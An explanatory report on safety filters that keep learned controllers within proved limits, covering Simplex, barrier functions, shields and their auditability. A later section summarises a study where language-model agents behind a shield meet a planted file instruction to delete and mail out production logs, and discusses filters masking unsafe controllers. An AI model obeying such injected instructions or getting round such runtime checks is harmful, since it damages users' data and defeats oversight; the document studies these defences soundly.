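# Can a safety filter make a learned controller predictable or auditable?

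## Safety filters, opaque controllers and what is asked of them

A safety filter is a component that sits between a controller and the machine it drives. It checks each action before the machine carries it out, and passes, changes or replaces the action so that a stated safety rule keeps holding. Engineers fit such filters to aircraft, cars, walking robots and robot arms, and the idea predates the current interest in machine learning. Filters have become more important with learned controllers, which are programs, usually neural networks, that nobody wrote line by line and nobody can fully check by reading. A filter lets operators use such a program to run a machine and still promise something about what the machine will do. People in the field disagree about how much operators can promise, and about what an outsider can learn about the program from a proven filter.

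In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A safety filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). The controller in this case was the pilot, and Auto GCAS didn't need access to the pilot's mind because it worked from the aircraft's state, terrain data and a single recovery manoeuvre. Engineers hope to supervise neural networks in the same way.

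### Controllers, closed loops and learned policies

A controller is a rule that turns the state of a machine into an action. The state, written x, is a list of numbers that is enough to describe the machine at a given moment, such as its position and speed. The action, written u, is what the controller can set directly. Each action changes the state, and the controller turns the new state into the next action, forming a closed loop.

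The example throughout is a cart on a straight track. Its position is x, in metres. The controller commands its velocity u, in metres per second, and the cart reaches that velocity instantly. A wall stands at x = 10, and the safety rule is that the cart must never pass it. Suppose the controller is u = 12 − x, which steers the cart towards the 12-metre mark and slows it on the way. In closed loop, this controller drives the cart into the wall at 2 metres per second, although the danger is not obvious from the formula alone. Hobbs and colleagues point out that safety is a property of the closed loop and is undefined for a machine without its controller.

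Driving this cart doesn't require machine learning. A good rule is much harder to write down for a drone in gusty wind or a robot on legs, so engineers often let a program find one by reinforcement learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up. A learning program, the agent, outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation of the new state and a numerical reward. Over many episodes, the agent learns a policy, a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible. The policy is therefore a controller learned by trial and error. The agent usually aims to maximize a discounted sum, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. To learn, it has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it has no data on, some of which will be bad. Designers can penalize unsafe actions, but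 Könighofer and colleagues note that this does not guarantee safety, even after exploration has ended and the agent only exploits what it has learned.

In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, whose parameters are a large array of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs earn good reward. An observer can feed the network the input x = 8 and see that it returns 5, but can't tell why from the parameters. The penalty for hitting the wall may have been too small, or the cart may seldom have been this close to the wall during training, and the output at x = 8.1 may have a different cause. A controller is opaque in this sense when an observer can see its outputs but cannot read the reasons for them from its parameters.

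Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, trace the difficulty to the training data. Much of what a learned controller does comes from that data and appears in no written specification, so an engineer has little to check the network against. Testing does not easily make up for this, because dangerous situations are rare. The survey cites estimates that automated driving would need hundreds of millions of miles of testing to reach the acceptance rate the field commonly requires. It also calls learned controllers "at least partially black-box", which is a useful qualification because opacity is a matter of degree.

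### The safe set and forward invariance

To enforce a rule, a filter has to act before the system breaks it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies a rule against collisions, but no driver or computer can stop it in time. The constraint set contains all the states in which the rule currently holds. The smaller safe set contains only those from which some choice of available actions can keep the rule satisfied forever.

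The gap between the constraint set and the safe set depends on what the machine can do. If the cart could change its speed only by braking, at no more than 5 metres per second squared (the limit in an example by Hess and colleagues), it would need v²/10 metres to stop from speed v, or 3.6 metres from 6 metres per second. At x = 8 and that speed, it would have only 2 metres left and would pass 10 however hard it braked. The simpler cart, whose velocity the controller sets directly, can stop wherever it is, so its safe set, like its constraint set, is every position up to and including 10.

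A set is forward invariant when a system that starts inside it never leaves. If the starting state lies in such a set, and no state in the set breaks the rule, then the rule holds for all time, and nobody has to examine every future moment. Nagumo's theorem gives a test for forward invariance. If a function h is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside, the set is forward invariant if the motion of the closed loop does not make h decrease at any point of the boundary, where h = 0. For the cart, h = 10 − x, the distance left to the wall. That distance shrinks at rate u, so the test requires only that the velocity be zero or negative at x = 10.

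Finding some safe set is usually easy. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) observe in *The Safety Filter* that a robot that never moves will never collide, though it also does nothing useful. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway. Engineers want the largest possible safe set because it leaves the controller more freedom. This set is hard to compute because the standard numerical method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

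### Three ways to filter an action

The literature has many names for the same few parts. Hobbs and colleagues use the terms primary controller and run time assurance mechanism, while Hess and colleagues use nominal controller and safety filter. In this report, the base controller is the learned policy that proposes actions, and the raw proposal is its output before any correction. The executed action is the action that reaches the machine. An intervention is a step at which the executed action differs from the raw proposal. The composed controller, which drives the machine, is the base controller and the filter together.

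Simplex, the oldest of the three designs here, switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one (Crenshaw, 2008). The computer scientist Lui Sha, who supervised Crenshaw's thesis, set out the design in a 2001 paper. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting routine but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one safely if a small verified component stops it from altering the items and checks that its output is in order, and a timer cuts it off if it takes too long. If the output is out of order or the time runs out, the slow routine takes over, so the result is always correct and usually fast.

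Control is harder, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is the right one. But it is possible to tell whether the machine will still be recoverable afterwards, and that is enough. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose elaborate flight-control software is meant to keep the aircraft within the range that a second, simpler controller can handle. The second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which by then had been in use for more than 25 years.

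A Simplex filter therefore needs a safe set and a simple, trusted backup controller that keeps the machine inside it. In the version Hobbs and colleagues give as an algorithm, the filter computes the state that the raw proposal would lead to at the next step. The proposal passes if that state lies in the safe set; otherwise the backup controller's action replaces it. If the cart's filter runs once a second with "stop" as the backup, a proposal of 1 at x = 8 leads to 9 and passes. A proposal of 5 leads to 13, so the filter discards it and the cart stands still. When the safe set is too complicated to compute in advance, the filter can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends somewhere known to be safe. Auto GCAS is a filter of this kind.

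A switching filter's weakness is that it changes controllers abruptly. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues put a switching filter on a simulated inverted pendulum and gave it commands chosen to break the limits. The pendulum stayed safe, but near the edge of the safe set the motor command switched rapidly between the two controllers, which engineers call chattering. Some designs suppress chattering by keeping the backup active until a separate release condition is met.

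The second design replaces the switch with a correction. It uses a control barrier function, which is a function h that is non-negative exactly on the safe set, together with a limit on how fast h may fall. The condition is

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is the rate of change of h under the proposed action and α is an increasing function, chosen by the designer, with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition again. Among the actions that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the raw proposal. For a broad class of machines this search is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared distance to minimise and linear constraints to respect, and a computer can solve it afresh at every control step.

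For the cart the whole calculation fits in a few lines. With h = 10 − x, the rate of change is ḣ = −u. Taking α(h) = h, the condition becomes −u ≥ −(10 − x), or

u ≤ 10 − x.

At x = 8 the filter allows any velocity up to 2. A proposal of 5 becomes 2, the nearest allowed value, and a proposal of 1 passes unchanged. If the base controller proposes 5 at every position, a cart starting from x = 0 moves at that speed for one second and reaches x = 5. After that its speed falls in proportion to the distance left, so it keeps approaching the wall without touching it. The choice of α affects how the cart brakes more than whether it is safe. With α(h) = 2h the limit at x = 8 would be 4, and the cart would keep its speed longer and slow down harder. Hess and colleagues compare the two designs on a vehicle that approaches an obstacle at 6 metres per second under a controller that never brakes. The switching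 filter brakes at full force at the last safe moment, while the barrier filter starts earlier and brakes more gently.

The correction also discards information. At x = 8, the filter changes proposals of 3, 5 and 50 all to 2, so the original proposal cannot be recovered from the executed action alone. This mapping of many different unsafe proposals to one executed action is known as action aliasing.

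*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) presents a predictive filter that passes the controller's proposed action if it can still find a safe backup trajectory afterwards, and otherwise changes the action as little as necessary.

The third design, the shield, is for systems with finitely many states and actions, and amounts to a list of the allowed actions in each state. Könighofer and colleagues describe how to compute one by treating the environment as an opponent. The method starts with the states that break the rule. It marks as dangerous every state from which the environment can force the machine into one of them, whatever the agent does, then repeats this step with the enlarged set until it finds no more. The remaining states form the safe set, and the shield allows exactly those actions that keep the machine inside it whatever the environment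 does next. For a cart that moves in whole metres, once a second, at a velocity of −1, 0, 1, 2 or 5, the shield allows −1, 0, 1 and 2 at x = 8.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Once its valve is opened or closed, it must stay that way for three seconds, and water can flow in at up to 2 litres per second while none flows out. Opening the valve at 94 litres could therefore add 6 litres and fill the tank before the valve can be closed. The shield, which is computed from a game with 602 states, forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. This limit follows from the specification and the model of the tank together, though it does not appear in the specification.

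A shield can be placed before or after the agent. If it comes before, the agent chooses only from the shield's list of safe actions, so it never proposes 5 at x = 8. If it comes after, the shield replaces any unsafe action the agent proposes. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the replacement is an arbitrary safe action fixed in advance, unless the agent supplies a ranking, in which case the shield takes the highest-ranked safe action. A proposal of 5 at x = 8 can therefore become 0 under Simplex, 2 under the barrier filter, or any action on the list under a shield.

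When every action carries some risk, shields work with probabilities. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of each action in each state and blocks actions above a threshold, set at 0.01 or 0.001 in a test world with a slippery cliff above lava. An agent can stay within such a threshold at each step and still exceed it overall. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, the rule allows a 10 per cent chance of disaster over four steps, and one action carries a 10 per cent chance each time it is taken. The shield calculates the risk at each step assuming the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, so it allows the risky action every time. An agent that takes it four times in a row runs a risk of about 34 per cent.

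### Levels of prediction and objects of an audit

A system is predictable if an observer can say in advance what it will do, but this can require more or less detail. The least demanding predictions are about limits, such as that the cart will not pass x = 10. More demanding ones are about outcomes, such as whether the cart will reach a loading bay at x = 9 and stop there. The most demanding are about single actions, such as what velocity the cart will adopt the next time it is at x = 8.

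With the barrier filter in place, three base controllers that always propose 0, 5 and −5 all keep the cart from passing the wall. Starting from x = 0, the first cart stays still, the second gradually approaches the wall and the third keeps moving away from it. An observer who knows the filter but not the controller can predict that the cart will not pass the wall, but not which of these paths it will take. At x = 8, the observer knows only that the next action will not exceed 2.

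Computer scientists make a related distinction between safety properties, which say that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which say that something good eventually does. If a drone must "eventually" arrive, no finite record of its flight can show that it has failed, because it might still get there. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a shield can guarantee such a property only under further assumptions about the agent. But they count "the UAV must reach the target within 30 minutes" as a safety property, because the drone has failed if it hasn't arrived by the deadline. Whether a rule sets a limit or requires an outcome therefore depends partly on its wording.

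A system is auditable if an outsider can check a stated claim about it from documents, records and tests. The claim may concern the filter, the composed controller or the base controller. For the filter, the auditor checks the definition of the safe set, the model of the machine, the proof and the code. In the cart example, this means checking the short derivation of u ≤ 10 − x. Hess and colleagues argue that an explicit safe set makes the safety argument transparent and traceable in a way that learned controllers rarely achieve. For the composed controller, the auditor can run tests with the filter on and review the log of executed actions. The requirements for Auto GCAS, for example, include recording data about each automatic recovery. For the base controller, the evidence is its parameters, its raw proposals if anyone kept them, and the filter-off test, in which engineers run the controller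 without its filter, normally in simulation.

Few people dispute that an outsider can audit a filter's proof, or that, if the proof is sound, the composed controller will stay within the stated limits whatever base controller it uses, provided the model, sensors and rule are right. People do dispute how often those conditions hold in the field, and how useful a guarantee about limits is to someone who needs to predict the composed controller's outcomes or single actions. At all three levels (limits, outcomes and single actions), they also disagree about whether an outsider needs to predict or audit the base controller once a filter is in place, what the filter's records reveal about it, and whether present methods could interpret it.

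There are three competing views on what makes a machine with a learned controller predictable or auditable. The first is that a verified filter is enough, and the base controller can stay opaque. The second is that the filter hides the controller, so the filtered machine's good behavior is no evidence of what the network has learned. The third is that both the filter and the base controller must be readable.

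## The view that a verified filter is enough

People who think a verified filter is enough want to base the safety case, which is the argument and evidence that a machine is safe enough to operate, on the filter instead of the learned controller. Engineers often retrain and replace learned controllers, and each version can behave differently from the last, so a safety case based on the controller has to be reexamined for every new version. With a safety case based on the filter, engineers could retrain or replace the controller without a new safety argument, and nobody would need to know how the controller works.

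Hobbs and colleagues take this position for aircraft and other safety-critical machines. They argue that checking the filter gets no harder as the base controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the check when the controller changes. Wabersich and Zeilinger describe the machine and its filter together as a new, "safe" machine, on which any reinforcement learning algorithm can run as if there were no constraints. They contrast this with methods whose guarantees apply to only one policy, and often to only one task.

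### From factory upgrades to learned controllers

The idea is older than deep learning and began with factory software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a way to improve a plant's yield with a small change to the control program. The line manager refused to install the change because the technician who wrote the program had left, and the last attempt to edit it had halted production and cost thousands of dollars.

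The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the same software on several computers and take a majority vote. This doesn't help against a design error, because every copy has it. It also makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the ones still running the old software outvote them. If they upgrade a majority and the new software has a bug, the system fails.

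Simplex, the switching design, avoids this by checking what happens to the machine instead of comparing the controllers' outputs. Two controllers may issue different commands as long as both keep the machine within its requirements. Those requirements cover inputs, outputs and the machine's state, but not the controllers' internal states, so a neural network can later replace a hand-written program. In a demonstration with an inverted pendulum, Sha and colleagues let audience members rewrite the controller while it was running and insert any bug they liked. They report that the changes could improve control of the pendulum but could not degrade it.

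In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied the design to a standard semiconductor manufacturing process. Sha gave the principle its slogan, "using simplicity to control complexity", in a 2001 paper.

By 2008 Sha was stating outright that the approach works with any controller. His sorting system, which checks the fast routine's output, stays correct whatever new routine replaces the fast one, even if a person sorts by hand. He also gives the example of an infusion pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. The pump has to be certifiably safe even though nobody can verify the patient. Engineers must still show that faults in the unverified part cannot corrupt the trusted part, that the trusted part always runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault they have assumed.

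### Why the proof covers every base controller

The proof is short. Call the safe set S, and let A(x) be the set of actions that the filter allows in state x. Before the machine runs, engineers prove two facts about every state x in S:

1. A(x) contains at least one action, usually the backup controller's.
2. Every action in A(x) leads to a next state that is also in S.

Suppose the machine starts in S and the base controller proposes an action. The filter passes the action if it is in A(x) and otherwise substitutes one that is. Either way, the executed action is in A(x), so by the second fact the next state is in S. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the machine never leaves S.

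This argument holds whatever the base controller proposes, whether the proposal comes from a neural network, a random number generator or someone trying to cause a crash. In the cart example, with a filter that acts once a second, A(x) consists of the velocities u ≤ 10 − x, so the next position, x + u, is at most 10. To prove the same thing about a particular network without a filter, an engineer would have to show that its output stays within this limit at every position on the track, and do so again after each round of training.

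The filter can itself contain a neural network if someone has verified the property that the proof requires. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a switching filter whose safe set comes from a trained network. The verification covers that network together with one fixed backup policy, and the base controller can be arbitrary. But the verification applies to a neural approximation of how the machine moves under the backup policy, so a guarantee about the real machine also depends on how good that approximation is.

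### When nobody has verified the backup either

Classical Simplex needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe in advance. They can do this for simple machines, but they have no direct method for most nonlinear ones. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, where both the base controller and the backup can be unverified, and even wrong.

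The filter always keeps a stored plan, a sequence of commands that it has already checked. At each step, the base controller proposes a command, and the backup controller proposes a plan that starts with this command and then brings the machine to safety. A self-driving car's plan might be to carry out the proposed command, then steer to the side of the road and stop. The filter simulates the plan or, if there is uncertainty about the machine or its surroundings, computes all the states that the plan could lead to. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored one, and the machine executes the new plan's first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the machine executes the next command of the stored plan.

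A plan passes only if it is "permanently safe", meaning the machine stays within its limits while it carries out the plan's commands and then repeats the last one forever. The safety proof is again an induction. The stored plan is permanently safe at the start, the filter replaces it only with another permanently safe plan, and a permanently safe plan remains so after its first step is carried out and removed. The machine therefore always has a safe plan to follow, whatever either controller proposes.

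Runtime checking thus replaces the missing verification, but it needs a safe initial plan, a correct checker, an accurate model of the machine, and a way to tell from a finite simulation that a plan will stay safe forever. For the robots in one of the case studies, the test was that the straight lines along which any two robots are heading at the end of the plan must not cross.

In that simulation, seven robots started on a circle and had to swap sides. Mehmood and colleagues weakened both planners by cutting their computation short. At step 11 the backup produced a plan in which two robots' paths crossed, so the filter rejected it and used the stored plan instead, which kept the robots apart. With twelve robots, the filter rejected the proposed plan ten times, but all twelve reached their targets. The smallest separation was 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7.

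The second case study used simulated F-16s that all flew towards the centre of a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks for collision avoidance, based on a system designed for two aircraft. When three aircraft used the networks without the filter, two of them came within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. With the filter set to keep them 1,500 feet apart, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with fifteen. The aircraft avoided one another by flying something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed or anticipated, so the filter made the minimum distance predictable but not the route. The filter made its forecasts with the same F-16 model that simulated the aircraft, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the model is wrong.

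### Certifying a set of actions

All of these proofs assume that the filter has access to the machine's true state. Real filters work from noisy sensors, and some of them check proposals with statistical tests that are occasionally wrong. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) examine when the guarantee still holds for every base controller under these conditions, and show that one common way of testing proposals breaks it.

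Suppose a filter tests each proposed action separately and wrongly admits a bad action 5 per cent of the time. If the filter rejects an action, the base controller tries another, as many planners and language models do. Suppose also that all the available actions are bad and that the tests err independently. The chance that the filter rejects all of the first ten candidates is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so it admits a bad one about 40 per cent of the time. With 50 candidates, the chance of admitting a bad one is 92 per cent. Retrying is enough to produce this result, without any bad intent in the controller, even though each test has the error rate its designers promised.

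These figures depend on the tests' errors being independent. If the ten tests always erred together, the risk would stay at 5 per cent, and if no two ever erred together, it would be 50 per cent. Wan and colleagues therefore don't claim that retrying always raises the risk. They argue that the error rate for one candidate can't be taken as the error rate for a controller that can keep trying.

The proposed remedy is to certify a whole set of actions before considering the controller's proposal. An action is viable in a given state if it obeys the rule and leaves the backup able to take over. At each step the filter outputs a certified set, which is meant to contain only viable actions. The filter must then limit the chance that the set contains any non-viable action. If that chance is 5 per cent, the risk at that step stays at 5 per cent whether the controller makes ten proposals or a thousand,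 because the filter checks them all against the same set.

Suppose the cart's sensor indicates that its position is between 7.8 and 8.2. A velocity of up to 1.8 is safe at every position in that range, so the filter certifies the set u ≤ 1.8. Some of these velocities may be unsafe if the true position is outside the range, but retrying doesn't make that more likely, because every attempt relies on the same position estimate. A more precise sensor would narrow the range and let the filter allow higher velocities.

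The guarantee also requires a no-bypass rule. The machine executes the controller's proposal if it is in the certified set, and otherwise the backup takes over. The base controller must have no other route to the motors and no way to enlarge the set. A filter that skipped its checks whenever the controller reported high confidence would break this rule, because a bad controller could always report high confidence.

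Theorem 1 has two parts. The first concerns a single step:

worst-case chance of executing a non-viable proposal = chance that the certified set contains a non-viable action.

The worst case is over all base controllers, including ones with access to the true state and every sensor error so far. One direction of the proof follows from the no-bypass rule. The machine executes only proposals in the set, so it can execute a bad action only if the set contains one. The other direction uses a hostile controller that has access to both the true state and the set, and proposes a bad action whenever the set contains one. The worst-case chance of executing a bad action therefore equals the chance that the set contains one.

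The second part covers a whole run of T steps. In the form that a filter with noisy sensors would use, the bound is

chance of breaking the rule ≤ Γ + Σε + η.

- Γ is the chance that the true state falls outside the filter's estimated range at any point in the run.
- ε is the chance, at a given step, that the filter's computation admits an action that is not viable at every state in the range. Σε is the sum over all steps.
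- η is the chance that the design-time safety argument fails, for example because the backup doesn't recover the machine as promised.

The proof of this part is also brief. If the estimated range always contains the true state, the computation never admits a wrong action and the design-time argument holds, then every executed proposal is viable and every use of the backup is safe. The machine can therefore break the rule only if at least one of these conditions fails, and the chance of that is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing. For example, with Γ at 1 per cent, ε at 0.01 per cent on each of 100 steps and η at 0.1 per cent, the bound is 2.1 per cent. If the filter computes its set without random sampling, as the cart's filter does, ε is zero and the bound falls to 1.1 per cent.

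The bound stays the same if someone replaces the base controller, even in the middle of a run, provided that Γ, ε and η hold for every controller. Wan and colleagues point out that an estimate calibrated on a single controller's behaviour doesn't by itself meet this requirement. Suppose engineers estimate the cart's sensor error using one cautious controller that rarely goes near the wall. A new controller may spend most of its time there, where the sensor could be less accurate, and the old value of Γ may no longer apply. A safety case meant to hold for any controller can therefore depend on the old one through its data.

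Under the theorem, certifying the whole set is necessary and sufficient for a bound on non-viable proposals that holds for every controller. Together with the no-bypass rule and the design-time argument, it is also sufficient for keeping the safety rule, but it is not necessary, because a machine can execute a non-viable action without an accident. For example, a car may pass the point at which its backup could brake in time, and the base controller may then steer around the obstacle.

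The result is purely mathematical, and Wan and colleagues take the viable actions and the design-time argument as given. Simplex, barrier filters and shields are all special cases, because each already defines a set of allowed actions. A second theorem limits how reliable and useful any filter can be when its sensors cannot distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one.

### One certificate for seven software agents

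*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) applies the argument to software agents. These are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands, or tool calls, to read, write or delete a file, for example. The model corresponds to the base controller, and the surrounding software corresponds to the machine. Some calls can't be undone, and developers replace the models every few months.

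A file system has no equations of motion, so Baheri and Wei build their shield from logs. They first reduce the agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is in a protected directory and whether it has permission to write. Each combination of answers is a state. For each pair of state and call type, they count how often each next state followed in the logs, then calculate a margin of error for the resulting probabilities. They fix the number of observations to use for each pair before looking at the data, because the logging agent's choices affect which pairs appear. If a pair has too few observations, they list its possible outcomes and assume nothing else about their probabilities.

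The next step is a worst-case calculation. Let V_k(s) be an upper bound on the chance of reaching an unsafe state within k more calls from state s. V_0 is 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, and for any state that is neither unsafe nor halted

V_k(s) = max over permitted calls a, max over plausible probabilities q, of Σ q(s′) V_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The first maximum is what makes the certificate independent of the controller, since no agent can do worse than choose the riskiest permitted call every time. The second covers what the logs leave uncertain. If the resulting risk is over budget, the method forbids further calls until it fits. Halting and handing over to a human is always allowed, so some shield always qualifies.

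In a small grid world where Baheri and Wei knew the true probabilities, their shield certified a risk of at most 7.2 per cent. The exact worst case was 0.9 per cent, so the bound was valid but loose. A file-system sandbox was a harder test, because the logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A simpler shield treated the estimated probabilities as exact, so it gave hazards absent from the logs a probability of zero. It certified zero risk, but a hostile controller caused harm in every trial. Baheri and Wei's shield treated calls absent from the logs as potentially harmful and blocked those that could lead to damage. It forbade only 4.2 per cent of the state and call combinations, and the hostile controller caused no harm.

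They then put seven controllers behind this shield without refitting it. One was the scripted agent. The other six were three sizes of the open-weights language model Qwen2.5, each run at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of them, the first file the agent read contained an attack, a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. When the model proposed a forbidden call, the shield blocked it and asked again, and it halted the episode at the fourth refusal in a row. These retries add no risk here because the list of permitted calls depends only on the state.

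Without the shield, the controllers' rates of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7 per cent. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes ended unsafely. For any one controller, 150 safe episodes give 95 per cent confidence that its unsafe rate with the shield is below 2 per cent.

A clean record is what the theorem leads one to expect if its assumptions hold, so the experiment is mainly a test of those assumptions, in a sandbox that Baheri and Wei designed themselves. They assume that:

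- the yes-or-no facts and the chosen call capture everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next;
- harm is permanent, and halting is always possible and safe;
- the software responds to a call in the same way whichever model issues it;
- the list of possible outcomes for each call leaves nothing out.

The first assumption is the most demanding. Baheri and Wei check it with a statistical test for whether earlier states still help to predict the next one. When they removed the fact recording whether the agent had obtained confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of the seven cases it could examine. But they note that a test of this kind can never show that a set of facts is adequate. A real company's systems would need many more facts than the sandbox did.

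Guarantees in this field also differ in kind. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes formal guarantees about an abstract model, guarantees that hold for disturbances up to a certain size, and hardware test results, and argues that they should not all be labeled simply "safe". Baheri and Wei's certificate is a formal guarantee about an abstract model, and it holds with a stated confidence because it is based on data.

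### What the base controller still decides

Supporters of this view don't claim that a filter makes a bad controller good. Wabersich and Zeilinger say that a filter only has to keep the machine safe and might not control it well, so a filter is generally easier to find than a good policy. Mehmood and colleagues need a second proof, separate from the safety proof, to show that the base controller keeps full control. That proof holds only if each of the base controller's proposals leaves a safe way out, the backup always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the filter accepts every safe plan. Wan and colleagues say that a poor base controller leads to more rejected proposals and more frequent use of the backup. Hobbs and colleagues go further and say that a filter should add to engineers' confidence in the base controller's safety, not replace it.

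Baheri and Wei's results show how much the base controller still matters. They give figures for five of their seven controllers:

| Controller | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Task done without shield | Task done with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
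| Qwen2.5 7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

The same certificate covers all five, but the share of tasks they finish ranges from none to nearly all. The shield's design can also affect that share. The 3B model tended to change its permissions before it had confirmation. When the shield blocked the change and prompted the model again, the model often got the confirmation and finished the task. A shield that halted at the first refusal would have been just as safe, but fewer tasks would have been finished. Prompting again didn't help the 1.5B model, which opened every episode with the same forbidden call, and every episode ended in a safe halt with the task undone.

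## The view that a filter hides what the controller has learned

A good controller and a bad one can have the same safety record behind a verified filter, as Baheri and Wei's seven software agents did. An observer who saw only the episodes run with the filter couldn't have told from that record which agents were dangerous without it.

Wang (2026), in *Who Earns the Safety?*, calls this the filter-masking problem. If a learned controller keeps proposing unsafe actions and the filter keeps correcting them, the machine commits no violations and may well earn a high reward. Engineers who judge the controller by those two measures will approve it even if it has learned nothing about safety and the filter prevented every violation.

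On this view, a clean record is evidence that a controller is safe only to the extent that an unsafe controller would have been less likely to produce it. If the filter works as proved, an unsafe controller produces a clean record too. This doesn't cast doubt on the filter's proof, but it matters to people who want to know about the controller itself, such as whether it would be safe on another machine or what it would do if the filter stopped working.

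### How a controller can train without learning the rule

Engineers often keep the filter on during training so that the agent can explore without crashing. The filter then affects what the agent learns as well as what the machine does. Because of action aliasing, the cart at x = 8 moves at 2 whether the agent proposes 2 or 50. If the training program credits the reward to the raw proposal, both proposals earn the same reward, so training does not favor 2 over 50. The cart also never hits the wall, so the agent never receives the penalty for hitting it.

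Alshiekh and colleagues recognized this in 2017. When their shield replaces an action, designers can either penalize the agent's original proposal or give it the reward that the replacement earned. If they give it the reward, the best policy is likely to include unsafe proposals, and the agent "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions". A penalty discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that the agent stops making them. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield turns every unsafe proposal into a safe action.

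*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines whether an agent trained with a shield can learn a policy that is safe without it. Shielding improved performance during learning in every case, but the results suggest that the agents still needed the shield after training. An agent that never receives a negative reward for an unsafe action may treat it as a safe alternative.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) measured how unsafe such a policy can be. Three simulated robots learned to cross an arena with four obstacles, training behind a barrier filter with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. When the researchers removed the filter, every robot still reached its goal, but 98.3 per cent of episodes included a collision. The policy had learned to reach the goals but not to avoid collisions, which the filter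 had prevented during training.

Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons. The first is action aliasing. SAC estimates how much reward each action leads to, and it overestimates the reward from unsafe actions because the filter corrects them before the robot carries them out. With a different algorithm that learns only from executed actions, collisions fell to 8.0 per cent. The second reason is that the filter keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of how to get out of one. When sixteen robots shared the arena, they collided in every episode under either algorithm's policy.

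### Measuring violations before and after the filter

Wang proposes measuring the controller and its protective layers separately. The test case is heating control in simulated buildings, where the room temperature must stay within a comfort band. A barrier filter first adjusts each proposed action to respect the comfort band. A runtime guard then keeps the action close to settings found in logs of safe operation and rules out combinations that make no physical sense for the heating system.

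At every step, a model of the building predicts the next temperature under the raw proposal and under the executed action. The violation is how far the prediction falls outside the comfort band. Wang also records how far each layer moved the action, and reruns the controllers with the guard off.

The experiment covered two buildings, two heating periods, three electricity price profiles and five random seeds, for a total of 60 day-long episodes per method. One of the seven controllers followed hand-written rules. The other six used three kinds of model: a large neural network, a small one, and a small quantum circuit with about as many parameters as the small network. Wang trained each kind twice, once mainly to imitate logged safe actions and once with an added limit on how much the barrier filter could correct it.

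| Controller | Violation before the layers | Violation after the layers | Guard's share of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.736 | 0.302 | 0% |
| Large network, imitation | 0.035 | 0.050 | 85% |
| Large network, correction limit | 0.028 | 0.159 | 61% |
| Small network, imitation | 0.029 | 0.050 | 72% |
| Small network, correction limit | 0.053 | 0.363 | 53% |
| Quantum circuit, imitation | 0.048 | 0.316 | 57% |
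| Quantum circuit, correction limit | 0.043 | 0.305 | 47% |

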